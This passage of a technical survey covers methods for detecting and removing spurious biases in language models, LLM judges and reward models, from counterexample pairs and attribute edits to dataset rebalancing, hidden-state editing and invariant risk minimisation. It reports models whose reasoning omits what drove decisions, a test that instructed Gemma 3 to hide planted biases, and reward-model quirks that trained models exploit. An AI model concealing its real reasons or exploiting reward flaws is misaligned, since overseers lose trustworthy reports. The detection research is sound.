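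GPT-4's descriptions covered seven of BBQ's nine types of stereotype, but grouped gender, sexual orientation and religion under the "cultural association of a name". This is a useful check because the method had no list of stereotypes to work from. However, it is an easy check, because BBQ contains little besides these stereotypes and GPT-4 may well have been trained on text about the dataset.

### Other reasons for similar hidden states

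Du and colleagues infer that the hidden states in a counterexample pair share a bias, but their own examples show that many other explanations are possible.

Some of the dataset's labels are wrong. In one pair, the first question asks where the band Nirvana formed. One response correctly says Aberdeen, Washington, in 1987. The other is longer, says Seattle in 1985 and lists Kurt Cobain twice among the founders. The dataset labels the longer response as better, and Llama 2 agreed, so this counts as a correct prediction. The second question asks what "a thousand hundreds" means, and Llama 2 wrongly preferred a longer response that never gives the number. If we correct the first label, the two examples have the same correct answer and no longer form a counterexample pair. Llama 2 may still prefer longer responses, since it chose a longer and worse one both times, but whoever labelled the first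 example may have had the same preference.

The influential criterion makes this problem worse. When a good model gives a label a low probability, the label is often wrong, and researchers use this signal to clean datasets. Du and colleagues adjusted their thresholds to leave only 30 to 70 misses, so a few dozen bad labels could make up much of the sample. However, a person could check every miss in a sample this small.

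The same pair shows that one correct answer and one incorrect answer can fit several biases. Llama 2 chose the second response both times, so position would explain its answers as well as length does. Confidence might also explain them, because the shorter response to the second question includes the phrase "difficult to say for sure". Lopez-Paz notes more generally that learning what is invariant from labels alone is badly underdetermined, since each label carries only a few bits of information. Many pairs in a cluster can narrow the possible explanations, but only if the candidate features vary independently across the pairs.

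The named bias does not fit other pairs well. In one MNLI pair meant to show word overlap, the model wrongly predicted that the premise "That was Robert Frost" entails the hypothesis "Robert Frost was a poet". The word "poet" is not in the premise, and the model may have answered "entailment" because it knew that Frost was a poet.

The BBQ example has a different flaw. In the first question, both families are farm workers and the Mendez family uses housing vouchers. The model correctly answers that the Mendez family receives government benefits. In the second question, one man is a pharmacist and the other a farm worker, and the model wrongly answers that the pharmacist's family could buy a home without government help. GPT-4 attributes both answers to occupational status. This is plausible for the second answer but cannot explain the first, because both families in that question have the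 same occupation. Both answers are option B, but the letter refers to a different family in each question.

### Answers, formats and the geometry of hidden states

This kind of match is expected given the choice of hidden state. A model computes its next token from the top-layer state at the last position, so if the answer is that next token, nearly identical states will nearly always lead to the same answer. Two states may then be close only because the model was about to output "B" both times. Any confident wrong answer of "B" could pair with any correct answer of "B", whatever the reasons behind them.

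The number of pairs fits this explanation. The 30 to 70 misses produced between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs, so each miss had at least 140 partners on average. A miss with that many partners probably doesn't share a specific superficial feature with all of them.

The prompts also share a format. If every prompt ends with the same instruction, the last token is the same word in the same role, and much of its hidden state may encode the task. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with the individual vectors orthogonal to one another and to the shared one. Any two states then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, even though their individual parts have a similarity of zero. Subtracting the average state from each would reduce the similarity to about zero.

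Two reported figures suggest that something like this happened. About 85% of the positions in a pair did not count as similar, even though the whole states passed the similarity threshold. And the first two principal components explained over 96% of the variation in the shared vectors, which originally had thousands of positions. Du and colleagues conclude that the remaining components are mostly noise. Alternatively, a few very large values may dominate both the cosine and the components, and these values may reflect the predicted answer or the format. The clusters could then correspond partly to the model's answers instead of to different biases.

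Several comparisons could test this, but Du and colleagues report none of them. One could compare each pair with other pairs that received the same answer, to check whether the selected states are unusually close. One could also subtract the average state for each task and answer before measuring similarity, or use an earlier layer, before the model's answer is determined. Finally, one could give GPT-4 random pairs with one hit, one miss and the same answer. If it named position and length bias there too, the hidden states would be contributing little.

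The random pairs would be an especially useful control because the prompt tells GPT-4 that the model relies on the same type of bias across the examples and asks which one it is. It also tells GPT-4 to ignore the quality of the responses, the most obvious legitimate reason for a verdict. GPT-4 was trained on text about position and length bias, so it could name them without good evidence.

Du and colleagues offer some evidence that the clusters are meaningful. They could hardly find a pattern in the outlier pairs, which belonged to no cluster, but easily saw patterns in the clustered pairs. However, they knew which pairs were which. The outliers had also passed the earlier criteria, so meeting those criteria alone does not guarantee a visible bias. Accuracy on most of the tests rose when they told the models to ignore the named features, but this is at best indirect support for the clusters.

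The search therefore identifies possible biases to test. Testing whether length affects a judge, for example, requires changing the length and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Proposing a bias and testing it with edits

In newer methods, a language model first proposes attributes that might affect a decision, then writes test pairs for them. These are attribute-swap pairs, not counterexample pairs, and they don't require access to hidden states.

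Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues used this approach in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) to look for biases that models do not mention in their written reasoning. They studied seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They sorted the inputs for each task into ten groups and picked three from each. A language model read these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and listed attributes that might sway a biased human. It also proposed two edits for each attribute, one to strengthen it and one to weaken or reverse it.

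A second model then wrote both versions of many inputs, and a third judged whether they differed only in the intended attribute. The researchers kept an attribute if at least 75% of its sampled pairs passed. This check removed 235 of 556 attributes. Résumé length failed because the edits also removed achievements and job details, so a preference for the longer version could be reasonable. Age failed because the edits changed how much experience the applicant had. School prestige failed partly because the edits had turned a Harvard bachelor's degree into a two-year degree from a community college.

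To decide whether an attribute matters, Arcuschin and colleagues count only the pairs with different decisions. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and c the number in which it accepts only the other version. McNemar's test uses the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and asks whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. Random changes tend to cancel out, as they do in a signed regression, so the test deals with one of the problems for which other researchers use matched paraphrases. But it can't remove a side effect that always accompanies the attribute, such as the odd phrase "male Director of Information Technology", which one of the gender edits produced.

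The researchers also correct for testing many attributes at once. Suppose a model changes its decision on 100 of 1,000 pairs, 60 in one direction and 40 in the other. If only one attribute were tested, this would be borderline evidence of an effect of two percentage points. With 80 attributes, the split would have to be about 68 to 32 to meet the corrected threshold.

The last step discards an attribute if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Someone reading the model's reasoning would probably miss the influence of the attributes that remain.

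### Unmentioned biases in seven models

The detected effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women. Across all three tasks, every detected gender effect favoured women and every detected race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite bias, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so the direction of the bias might differ for other occupations.

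The method also found effects outside the usual demographic categories. Both Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. In one case, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded request for a holiday loan and called the holiday a "significant red flag". When the same request was worded formally, with the same income and credit score, the model approved the loan and judged the applicant's finances strong enough to outweigh the concern. Reasoning traces can therefore leave out the feature that changed the decision, which is a problem for Lopez-Paz's suggestion that they may reveal what is invariant better than bare labels do.

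The list leaves out many of the largest effects. Better English raised acceptance by 21.5 percentage points in a follow-up hiring test, but 79% of the model's responses cited it, so it did not count as unmentioned. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions, largely because its responses often discussed applicants' backgrounds openly. Those backgrounds may still have affected its decisions.

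To test how many biases the method misses, the researchers planted 40 by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular loan applicants and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method found 34 of them and missed the other six because it wrongly judged that the model had mentioned them. All the planted attributes came from the method's own list of proposals, so the test shows that the method can usually detect a bias on its list, but not how many biases the list omits.

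The results also depend on how the editing model carries out the edits. When the researchers generated new résumé pairs for Gemma 3 12B, the estimated effect of being female was 2.0 percentage points in two runs and 0.2 in the third. It can also be unclear what an edit changes. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, which could be a preference for language skills or for Hispanic applicants. In a follow-up on four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that ethnicity plays a part. But each comparison used only 200 pairs, none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the follow-up did not include QwQ-32B.

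### Finding biases in judges and reward models

In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use a related method to look for biases in judge models. They start with seven known biases and rewrite the worse response in each comparison to appeal to one of them. When the judge wrongly prefers the rewritten response, they have it explain its verdict, and a second model checks the explanations for signs of other biases. They test each new candidate by adding it to the worse responses in another dataset, then add the successful ones to the list and repeat the process.

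The method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per judge, including a preference for novelty and for exact matches with a source text. These counts are probably too high. A candidate passes if it raises the judge's error rate by any amount, with no test of statistical significance, so an edit with no real effect could pass about half the time. The judge with the most confirmed biases, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was wrong on 48.6% of the original comparisons, hardly better than guessing. The average increases in error rate are more convincing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

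Reward models are a natural target because a language model trained on their scores will learn to exploit their biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine candidate biases over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. A person listing possible biases might well have included invented content but probably not redundant spacing.

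In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer receives two responses to the same prompt, along with which one scored higher, and suggests features that could account for the difference. An editing model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the feature matters, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. The researchers reward the explainer for suggestions that pass both tests.

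In one example, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The higher-scoring response works through the steps and arrives at 24, while the other just states that v is 4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the second response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model evidently gave higher scores to responses that showed steps, even when the solution was wrong.

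On new response pairs, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both tests, so the explanations do better than chance, but most still fail. Some successful edits also change more than the feature being tested. To test whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite their source, the editor changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems". The score rose, but the edit had also corrected the singular to the plural.

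He and his colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 response pairs scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B. They identified six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, covering more than the user asked, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and easier to test with a small edit.

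### What each approach can miss

Searching a dataset for counterexample pairs will not reveal a shortcut that gives the right answer on every example, however heavily the model relies on it. MNLI comes close to this for word overlap, since few of its examples contradict that shortcut. An editor can write the missing examples. Edits also work where there are no recorded answers, as with most hiring decisions, and on commercial models whose hidden states are not public.

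But an editor can test only the biases that someone proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues ask what might influence a biased human, which works well for finding prejudice but poorly for finding quirks such as a preference for extra spaces. BiasScope and *RewardExplainer* examine the model's verdicts or scores before proposing biases, which should help find such quirks. Du and colleagues' search can in principle find a bias that nobody has thought of, though GPT-4 still has to recognise it in the examples.

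The design of a test can also prevent it from finding a bias. Du and colleagues found position bias because the order of the responses is part of the prompt. Lai and colleagues randomise the order so that it won't distort their other results, and changing the text of a response would not reveal position bias anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues had to drop length because they could not shorten a résumé without losing information, whereas He and colleagues could pad a one-sentence answer without adding any.

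This is why older methods remain useful. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured specific biases in five strong reward models and found that the familiar preferences for length, flattery and overconfidence persist. They also found preferences related to answer order and to the style of particular language models.

The approaches could be combined by mining a dataset for suspects and then testing each with edits. Someone would still have to decide which confirmed influences are biases. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this to the user, while He and colleagues had GPT-5.5 filter the candidates. The decision is difficult for one of He and colleagues' six suspects, greater precision about uncertainty. They illustrate it with an answer that adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the prompt. A reward model should favour an honest estimate of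 uncertainty but not an invented one, and the two can look the same.

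## Removing a bias once the pairs are known

Once people decide that a feature's influence is a bias, they can tell the model to ignore the feature, rewrite the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the answer, or constrain the model so that it cannot use the feature. Anyone who can prompt the model can try the first, but the other two require control over the model's training or access to its internals.

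### Telling the model to ignore a feature

Du and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt. The first adds a sentence saying that a named feature, such as the position of a response, is unrelated to the goal of the task. The second includes solved examples, each the member of a counterexample pair that the model had got wrong. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on these examples, so the model should learn from them not to rely on it. This prompt ends with a general note not to use biased information.

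The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 13B in 2024. UnQover is a set of questions about stereotypes in which the text never contains the answer.

| Prompt | MNLI | HANS | BBQ | UnQover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.9% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 23.4% |
| No examples, biases named | 67.4% | 55.5% | 51.5% | 60.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 66.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% | 23.1% |
| Examples on which the shortcut misleads | 64.1% | 59.3% | 53.5% | 32.3% |

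Compared with ordinary examples, misleading ones raised accuracy on HANS by six points but lowered it on MNLI by two. Word overlap usually gives the right answer on MNLI, so a model that relies on it less may get some examples wrong that it used to get right. With Vicuna 13B, ordinary examples raised HANS accuracy from 38.3% to 62.5%, and misleading ones added only another 1.2 points.

GPT-4's hidden states are not public, so Du and colleagues gave it the biases they had found in Llama 2. Its accuracy rose on five of six test sets, including UnQover (from 88.9% to 98.7%), but fell on BBQ (from 90.7% to 87.0%). Answering "unknown" more often would produce both the rise on UnQover and the fall on BBQ, because "unknown" is always right on UnQover but wrong on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. Llama 2's large gain on UnQover could have the same cause.

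Instructions are unreliable on newer models too. Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to ignore race and gender, which reduced some group preferences but not all. The instruction also moved the answers further from those the models gave when the prompt did not mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance in log-odds was 3.85 without an instruction, 4.64 with it, and 9.24 when they instead asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. In one scholarship scenario, this last instruction turned a preference for men into a larger preference for women.

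A prompt can also work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants under four anti-bias instructions. The models showed little bias in simple prompts, but when the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found no prompting strategy that consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its prompted answers.

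### From zero information gain to equal counts

Sun and colleagues argue that a prompt can only suppress a bias, since it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They instead rewrite the data used for fine-tuning. After using Du and colleagues' search to name the biased features for each task, they aim for a dataset in which a biased feature B gives no information about the answer Y. The information gain is

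IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y|B) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know B. Writing out both entropies gives

IG(Y, B) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_y P(y|b) log₂[P(y|b)/P(y)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P(Y|b) from P(Y), which is never negative. The information gain can therefore be zero only if every inner sum is zero, which means that

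P(y|b) = P(y)

for every answer y and every value b that occurs in the data. In other words, the answer must be independent of the feature.

This does not yet require equal counts. If 70% of all reviews are positive, the condition holds when 70% of the reviews with a negation word and 70% of those without one are positive. Sun and colleagues also assume that all answers should be equally common, so that the model does not learn to favour one of them. With this extra assumption, the condition becomes

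N(y_i, b) = N(y_j, b)

where N counts the examples with a given answer and feature value. Every answer must occur equally often with each value of the feature. In practice they accept approximate equality.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 reviews:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 100 | 300 |
| Without a negation word | 400 | 200 |

The entropy of the answer is 1 bit. Knowing whether a review contains a negation word lowers it to about 0.88 bits, so the information gain is 0.12 bits. To remove this gain, a language model can add negation to 200 of the positive reviews while keeping them positive. Sun and colleagues give the example of changing "remembering" to "cannot forget" in a favourable review. There are then 300 positive and 300 negative reviews with negation, and 200 of each without it, so the information gain is zero.

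### Finding the smallest number of rewrites

Rewriting examples takes time and can introduce errors, so Sun and colleagues minimise it with a linear programme, a method for finding the lowest value of a sum under linear constraints. For each answer, the programme chooses how many examples to move from one feature value to another. It keeps the total moved as small as possible while making the final counts equal.

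In the example, let p be the number of positive reviews that gain a negation word and q the number of negative reviews that lose one. The first row is balanced when

100 + p = 300 − q

and the second row gives the same condition, p + q = 200. The minimum is therefore 200 rewrites, but any split between p and q is equally cheap. Rewriting changes the feature and leaves the answer alone, so equal counts are possible only if the answers are equally common to begin with. Sun and colleagues sampled their inference, paraphrase and sentiment data to make sure of this.

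Some features first have to be divided into categories. For inference and paraphrase questions, the feature was word overlap, sorted into three bands with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6. For question answering, it was the popularity of a person or place, classed as high or low. To change the popularity, the rewriter has to replace the person or place, which changes more than the biased feature.

Llama 3.1 8B produced the rewrites. The negation check used a word list and the overlap check used a calculation, but the popularity check relied on the model's own judgement. If a rewrite failed its check, the model could try again, up to three attempts in total.

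### Results of the rewriting

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original and the rewritten data. PAWS tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases when both sentences contain nearly the same words, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

| Test | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| PAWS | 62.2% | 65.3% |
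| TruthfulQA | 44.7% | 52.8% |

The gains on HANS and PAWS suggest that the model relies less on word overlap, and the loss on MNLI is small. But the model is still much less accurate on HANS than on MNLI, so it probably still uses this shortcut. The rewritten data also raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.5% to 67.0% on HANS and from 57.1% to 60.5% on PAWS, which shows that one model can prepare the data for another.

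The gain on TruthfulQA is the largest and the hardest to explain, because none of the balanced features is an obvious cause of misconceptions. Rewriting might have helped by making the data more varied. A rival method that rewrites examples to weaken suspicious words gained only 0.9 points on TruthfulQA, but it left the question-answering data unchanged. A better control, which Sun and colleagues did not include, would rewrite the same number of examples from every task without balancing the features.

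Researchers can also balance a dataset by discarding examples, but this leaves the model less to learn from. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on hospital data, where the hospital was the shortcut. In 47 cases, adding data from another hospital had made predictions worse, and balancing helped in 45 of them. In 61 other cases, the extra data had improved predictions, and balancing made them worse in 26 of those. Balancing helped more consistently when the researchers kept the size of the dataset fixed, which favours rewriting examples over discarding them.

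### Balancing one feature can unbalance another

Sun and colleagues balanced only the first feature listed for each task. Rewriting can also create a new shortcut. For example, a rewriter might balance negation words between positive and negative reviews by adding "cannot" to all 200 positive ones. If only ten negative reviews contain "cannot", a model that predicts "positive" for every review with that word will be right on 95% of them.

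The split between p and q matters here, even though it makes no difference to the linear programme. If all 200 rewrites are positive reviews, any pattern the rewriting model introduces will be correlated with positive sentiment. Rewriting 100 reviews of each kind removes that correlation but leaves a subtler one, because the rewritten reviews with a negation word are all positive and those without one are all negative. One solution would be to rewrite some of the other reviews too, without changing whether they contain negation, but a programme that minimises rewriting will never include these extra rewrites.

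*Debias It Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes models on synthetic pairs of biased and debiased text. The paper acknowledges that the data may contain quirks of the model that wrote it. Its evidence is also limited to benchmark scores, which cannot show whether the fine-tuned models process social cues differently or only give different answers.

Balancing every feature at once is impractical. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and many would contain few examples or none. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves shortcuts in the data, while too much removes meaningful signal.

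Even perfect balance does not make a model invariant, because a feature that is independent of the answer overall can still predict it in combination with other features, as in Eisenstein's toy grammar. The model can therefore keep using negation together with the surrounding words, which is an advantage, but an irrelevant feature such as the position of a response can also keep affecting the answer in some contexts.

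### Training on pairs with different answers

Another way to change the data is to train on both the original film reviews and the versions that Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit. Anything the workers left unchanged, such as the director's name, appears equally often with each answer, so training discourages the model from relying on it.

A model trained on counterfactual pairs attends to the causal features that editors changed, but it also neglects the causal features they left alone. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem myopia. Editors mostly change emotional words and keep the structure of the sentence. A model trained on such pairs gave a negative label to a review that called the film "predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained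 only on the original reviews was 99% confident that the review was positive.

The quality of the edits matters a lot. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 90.3% on three unfamiliar review datasets after training on the original reviews alone. Adding handwritten edits raised this to 91.6%, but adding one set of automatically generated edits lowered it to 81.6%. Fan and colleagues reduced the problem by treating the originals and edits as two environments for invariant risk minimisation, and by adding a penalty that pushes the model to represent the unedited, irrelevant parts alike. Accuracy rose to 93.0% with the handwritten edits and to 87.5% with the automatic ones, though the second figure is still below the 90.3% reached without edits.

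### Making a linear model ignore a difference

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, use pairs that should receive the same prediction, such as images of one patient from two X-ray machines. Their method, noisy counterfactual matching, turns each pair into a constraint on the model. A linear model gives an input x the score θᵀx, where θ is a list of weights. Two inputs x and x′ get the same score if

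θᵀ(x − x′) = 0

so the weights must be orthogonal to the difference between the inputs. Suppose the first number in each input determines the answer and the second is a shortcut. The pair (1, 3) and (1, −1) differs by (0, 4), so the constraint is 4θ₂ = 0. The model must give the shortcut no weight but can still use the first feature. Each further pair with a difference in a new direction can eliminate one more spurious feature.

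Real pairs rarely differ only in the shortcut. If the second input is (1.1, −1), the difference is (−0.1, 4), and the model keeps a small weight on the shortcut. If we add another imperfect pair with a difference of (0.1, 4), only zero weights are orthogonal to both differences, so the model can no longer predict anything.

Bai and colleagues avoid this by applying singular value decomposition, which ranks the main directions in a set of vectors by strength. They project only the strongest r directions out of all the training data, then fit an ordinary classifier to what remains. In the example, the strongest direction is exactly (0, 1), the shortcut.

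For logistic regression, they prove the following bound on the loss L in a new environment:

L_test ≤ L_train + ‖θ‖ [2√λ₁ ‖ε‖/(σ_s − σ_{s+1}) + √λ_{s+1}]

The values λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in descending order, measure how far the new environment shifts the inputs along each spurious direction. Here ε is the noise in the pairs, the σ values are the strengths of the directions in noise-free pairs, and s is the smaller of r and the true number of spurious directions. The first term in brackets grows with the noise, and the second measures the largest shift along any spurious direction that the method failed to remove.

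With perfect pairs that cover every spurious direction, both terms are zero and the test loss is no greater than the training loss. Without any pairs, the bracket is √λ₁, which is unbounded if the shift can be arbitrarily large. Removing too many directions deprives the classifier of useful features and raises L_train.

The proof assumes a linear model, limited noise, noise-free pairs that cover all the spurious directions, and environments that differ only in features that do not cause the answer. In a simulation with 20 spurious features, 20 noise-free pairs were enough for the model to match one trained directly on the test environment. Accuracy fell as the pairs became noisier.

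The other experiments used images, with a linear classifier on top of CLIP, an existing image model. In ColoredMNIST, the colour of a digit predicts its label in training but mostly points to the wrong label in the test. Ordinary training gave 9.3% accuracy on the test, and using the matched pairs raised this to 69.3%, close to the 73.0% of a classifier trained on the test environment. The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, where a classifier can use the background to guess the type of bird. Accuracy on the group with the worst results rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, while accuracy on data like the training data fell from 88.5% to 86.4%.

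### Editing the hidden states of a language model

Karvonen and Marks apply a similar idea inside language models. They use the synthetic decisions of Tamkin and colleagues to find a direction in the hidden states that separates, for instance, Black from white people. At each layer, they subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's, rescale the result, and shorten it to a vector u of length 1. They then change each hidden state v to

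v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. All applicants now have the same position in that direction, and the rest of the hidden state is unchanged. Setting the position to zero instead damaged some models badly. Gemma 3, for example, could no longer give valid answers.

Although the directions came from short synthetic texts, the edit also worked on real résumés. It kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. It also reduced bias when a résumé revealed race only by mentioning a historically Black institution such as Morehouse College, where deleting names would not have helped.

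The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by under 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral but by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma 3. It requires access to the model's hidden states, so an employer could not use it on a commercial model such as GPT-4o. Leaving the edit on for every task would also be unwise, since some questions call for different answers for different groups.

### Keeping the feature out of the input

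A model cannot use a person's race or gender if it never receives that information. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, so that it could remove these details and see what the copy decided. The models mostly accepted the copy's decision. But when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, and both sometimes left a gendered pronoun in the prompt.

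Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove the names of things and events from reasoning problems. A model that associates smoking with lung cancer may answer from that association instead of following the stated rules. GPT-4o-mini first replaces each event with a placeholder, so that "husband sets the alarm" becomes "{symbol_1} = 1". A program then replaces the placeholders with random capital letters. Because the letters change from one example to the next, the model can't rely on any particular letter to predict the answer. Gui and Ji fine-tune the model on these problems and convert the test problems the same way.

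The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with yes-or-no answers, after fine-tuning on answers alone with 100 examples, and on full reasoning steps with 90% of the data.

| Training | Familiar facts | Facts against common sense | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original names | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 100 examples, random letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
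| 90% of the data, original names | 100% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the data, random letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

Accuracy on facts that contradict common sense rose by about 20 points in both settings. Gui and Ji report that accuracy on familiar facts falls by no more than 3%, but with 100 examples it fell by almost 11 points. The method helped little on CLadder, a set of questions about causes and probabilities, once the model had plenty of training data. Accuracy on questions with nonsense names rose from 88.1% to 88.6%, while accuracy on those with familiar names fell from 95.4% to 93.1%.

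Replacing names with random letters suits problems in which names are irrelevant by design. In most other tasks, it would hide information the task requires. For example, if "penicillin" became "K" in a doctor's note about an allergy, the note would no longer identify the drug.

### If the diagnosis is wrong

All these methods depend on prior knowledge, but in different amounts. Balancing a dataset requires identifying the feature and being able to count and change it. Replacing names with letters requires the stronger assumption that the names never matter. Matched pairs require less, because a laboratory can photograph the same sample with two microscopes without knowing how the images differ, as long as it is sure the differences are irrelevant. Bai and colleagues think removing shortcuts is probably infeasible without any such knowledge, because the data alone may not be enough to distinguish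 a cause from a correlate.

Automatic searches do not always supply this knowledge. The features that Sun and colleagues' search identified as biased included the word "tragic" in sentiment analysis and similarity of meaning in natural language inference. The researchers balanced neither, which is fortunate because both can be legitimate evidence for the answer. Balancing "tragic" would mean writing many favourable reviews that contain the word, which would teach the model to give it less weight.

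Training with a mistaken constraint can do a lot of damage, whereas a mistaken prompt is easy to delete. When Bai and colleagues matched random pictures in Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 26.9%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training. Pairing each picture with its nearest neighbour gave 52.1%, so pairs chosen only because they look similar can be much worse than no pairs.

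Removing a correctly identified spurious feature does not always improve a model. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves that, for linear models with more features than training examples, removing the same spurious feature can lower the error on one test set and raise it on another. No measure based only on that feature and the answer can rule out a higher error, because the effect also depends on how the model uses its remaining features. A balanced count table therefore cannot replace testing the new model on data where the shortcut fails.

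## Invariant risk minimisation: the objective, a worked example and its limits

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model on data from separate environments, such as reviews from several websites, with a record of where each example came from. A shortcut's relation to the answer should change from one environment to another, and IRM penalises the model for relying on relations that change. Most methods for removing a bias require someone to name the shortcut or to supply pairs of inputs that expose it, but IRM requires neither. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They note that researchers normally shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys the information that IRM needs.

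### The two-level problem

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The risk R^e is the model's average loss in environment e. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data. IRM minimises the sum of the risks under a constraint:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

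subject to: in every training environment e, w minimises R^e(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. Under the constraint, no new classifier trained on the same features in a single environment could do better than w in that environment.

Suppose 60% of the reviews containing "not" are negative on one website and 90% are negative on another. A classifier trained only on the first site would give the word less weight than one trained only on the second, so no single classifier is best for both. The representation must leave the word out or combine it with other words so that the difference disappears.

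For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that

E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h]

be the same in every environment, for every value h of the features that the environments share. This resembles the test that Peters and colleagues use to find causes, except that IRM learns its own features and requires only the average answer to stay the same, so the noise around it can vary.

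A representation that discards the whole input also satisfies the constraint if the average answer is the same in every environment. The objective also minimises the risk, which makes the model keep useful features.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. After every change to Φ, one would have to find the best classifier for each environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

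minimise Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ

Φ now produces the whole prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the risk in an environment would change if we scaled all predictions up or down slightly. If the gradient is zero, 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and with λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

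The penalty uses the gradient because it changes smoothly as a shortcut fades from the representation. Penalising the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment would fail because that distance grows as the shortcut fades, then drops abruptly when it vanishes. For example, if Φ shrinks the shortcut by a factor of 1,000, the best classifier multiplies it by 1,000 to compensate. Fixing w also stops a model from lowering the penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging w to match, which would leave every prediction unchanged.

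IRMv1 is still the usual form of the method. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) apply it to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, with good results when they vary a shortcut's strength between environments.

### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

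The task is to predict Y from X₁, a cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y. For instance, X₁ might be the work that went into an essay, Y its grade, and X₂ how pleased the student looked afterwards. Let s be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

If we predict Y from a single variable X, the best coefficient is E[XY]/E[X²]. For X₁, the cause of Y, this is s/s, which is 1 in both environments. For X₂ it is 2s/(2s + 1), which changes from 2/3 in the first environment to 8/9 in the second.

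With squared error, the gradient in the penalty is

2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY])

For Φ = X₁ this is 2(s − s) = 0 in both environments. Now take Φ = 0.8X₂, a compromise between 2/3 and 8/9. The gradients are

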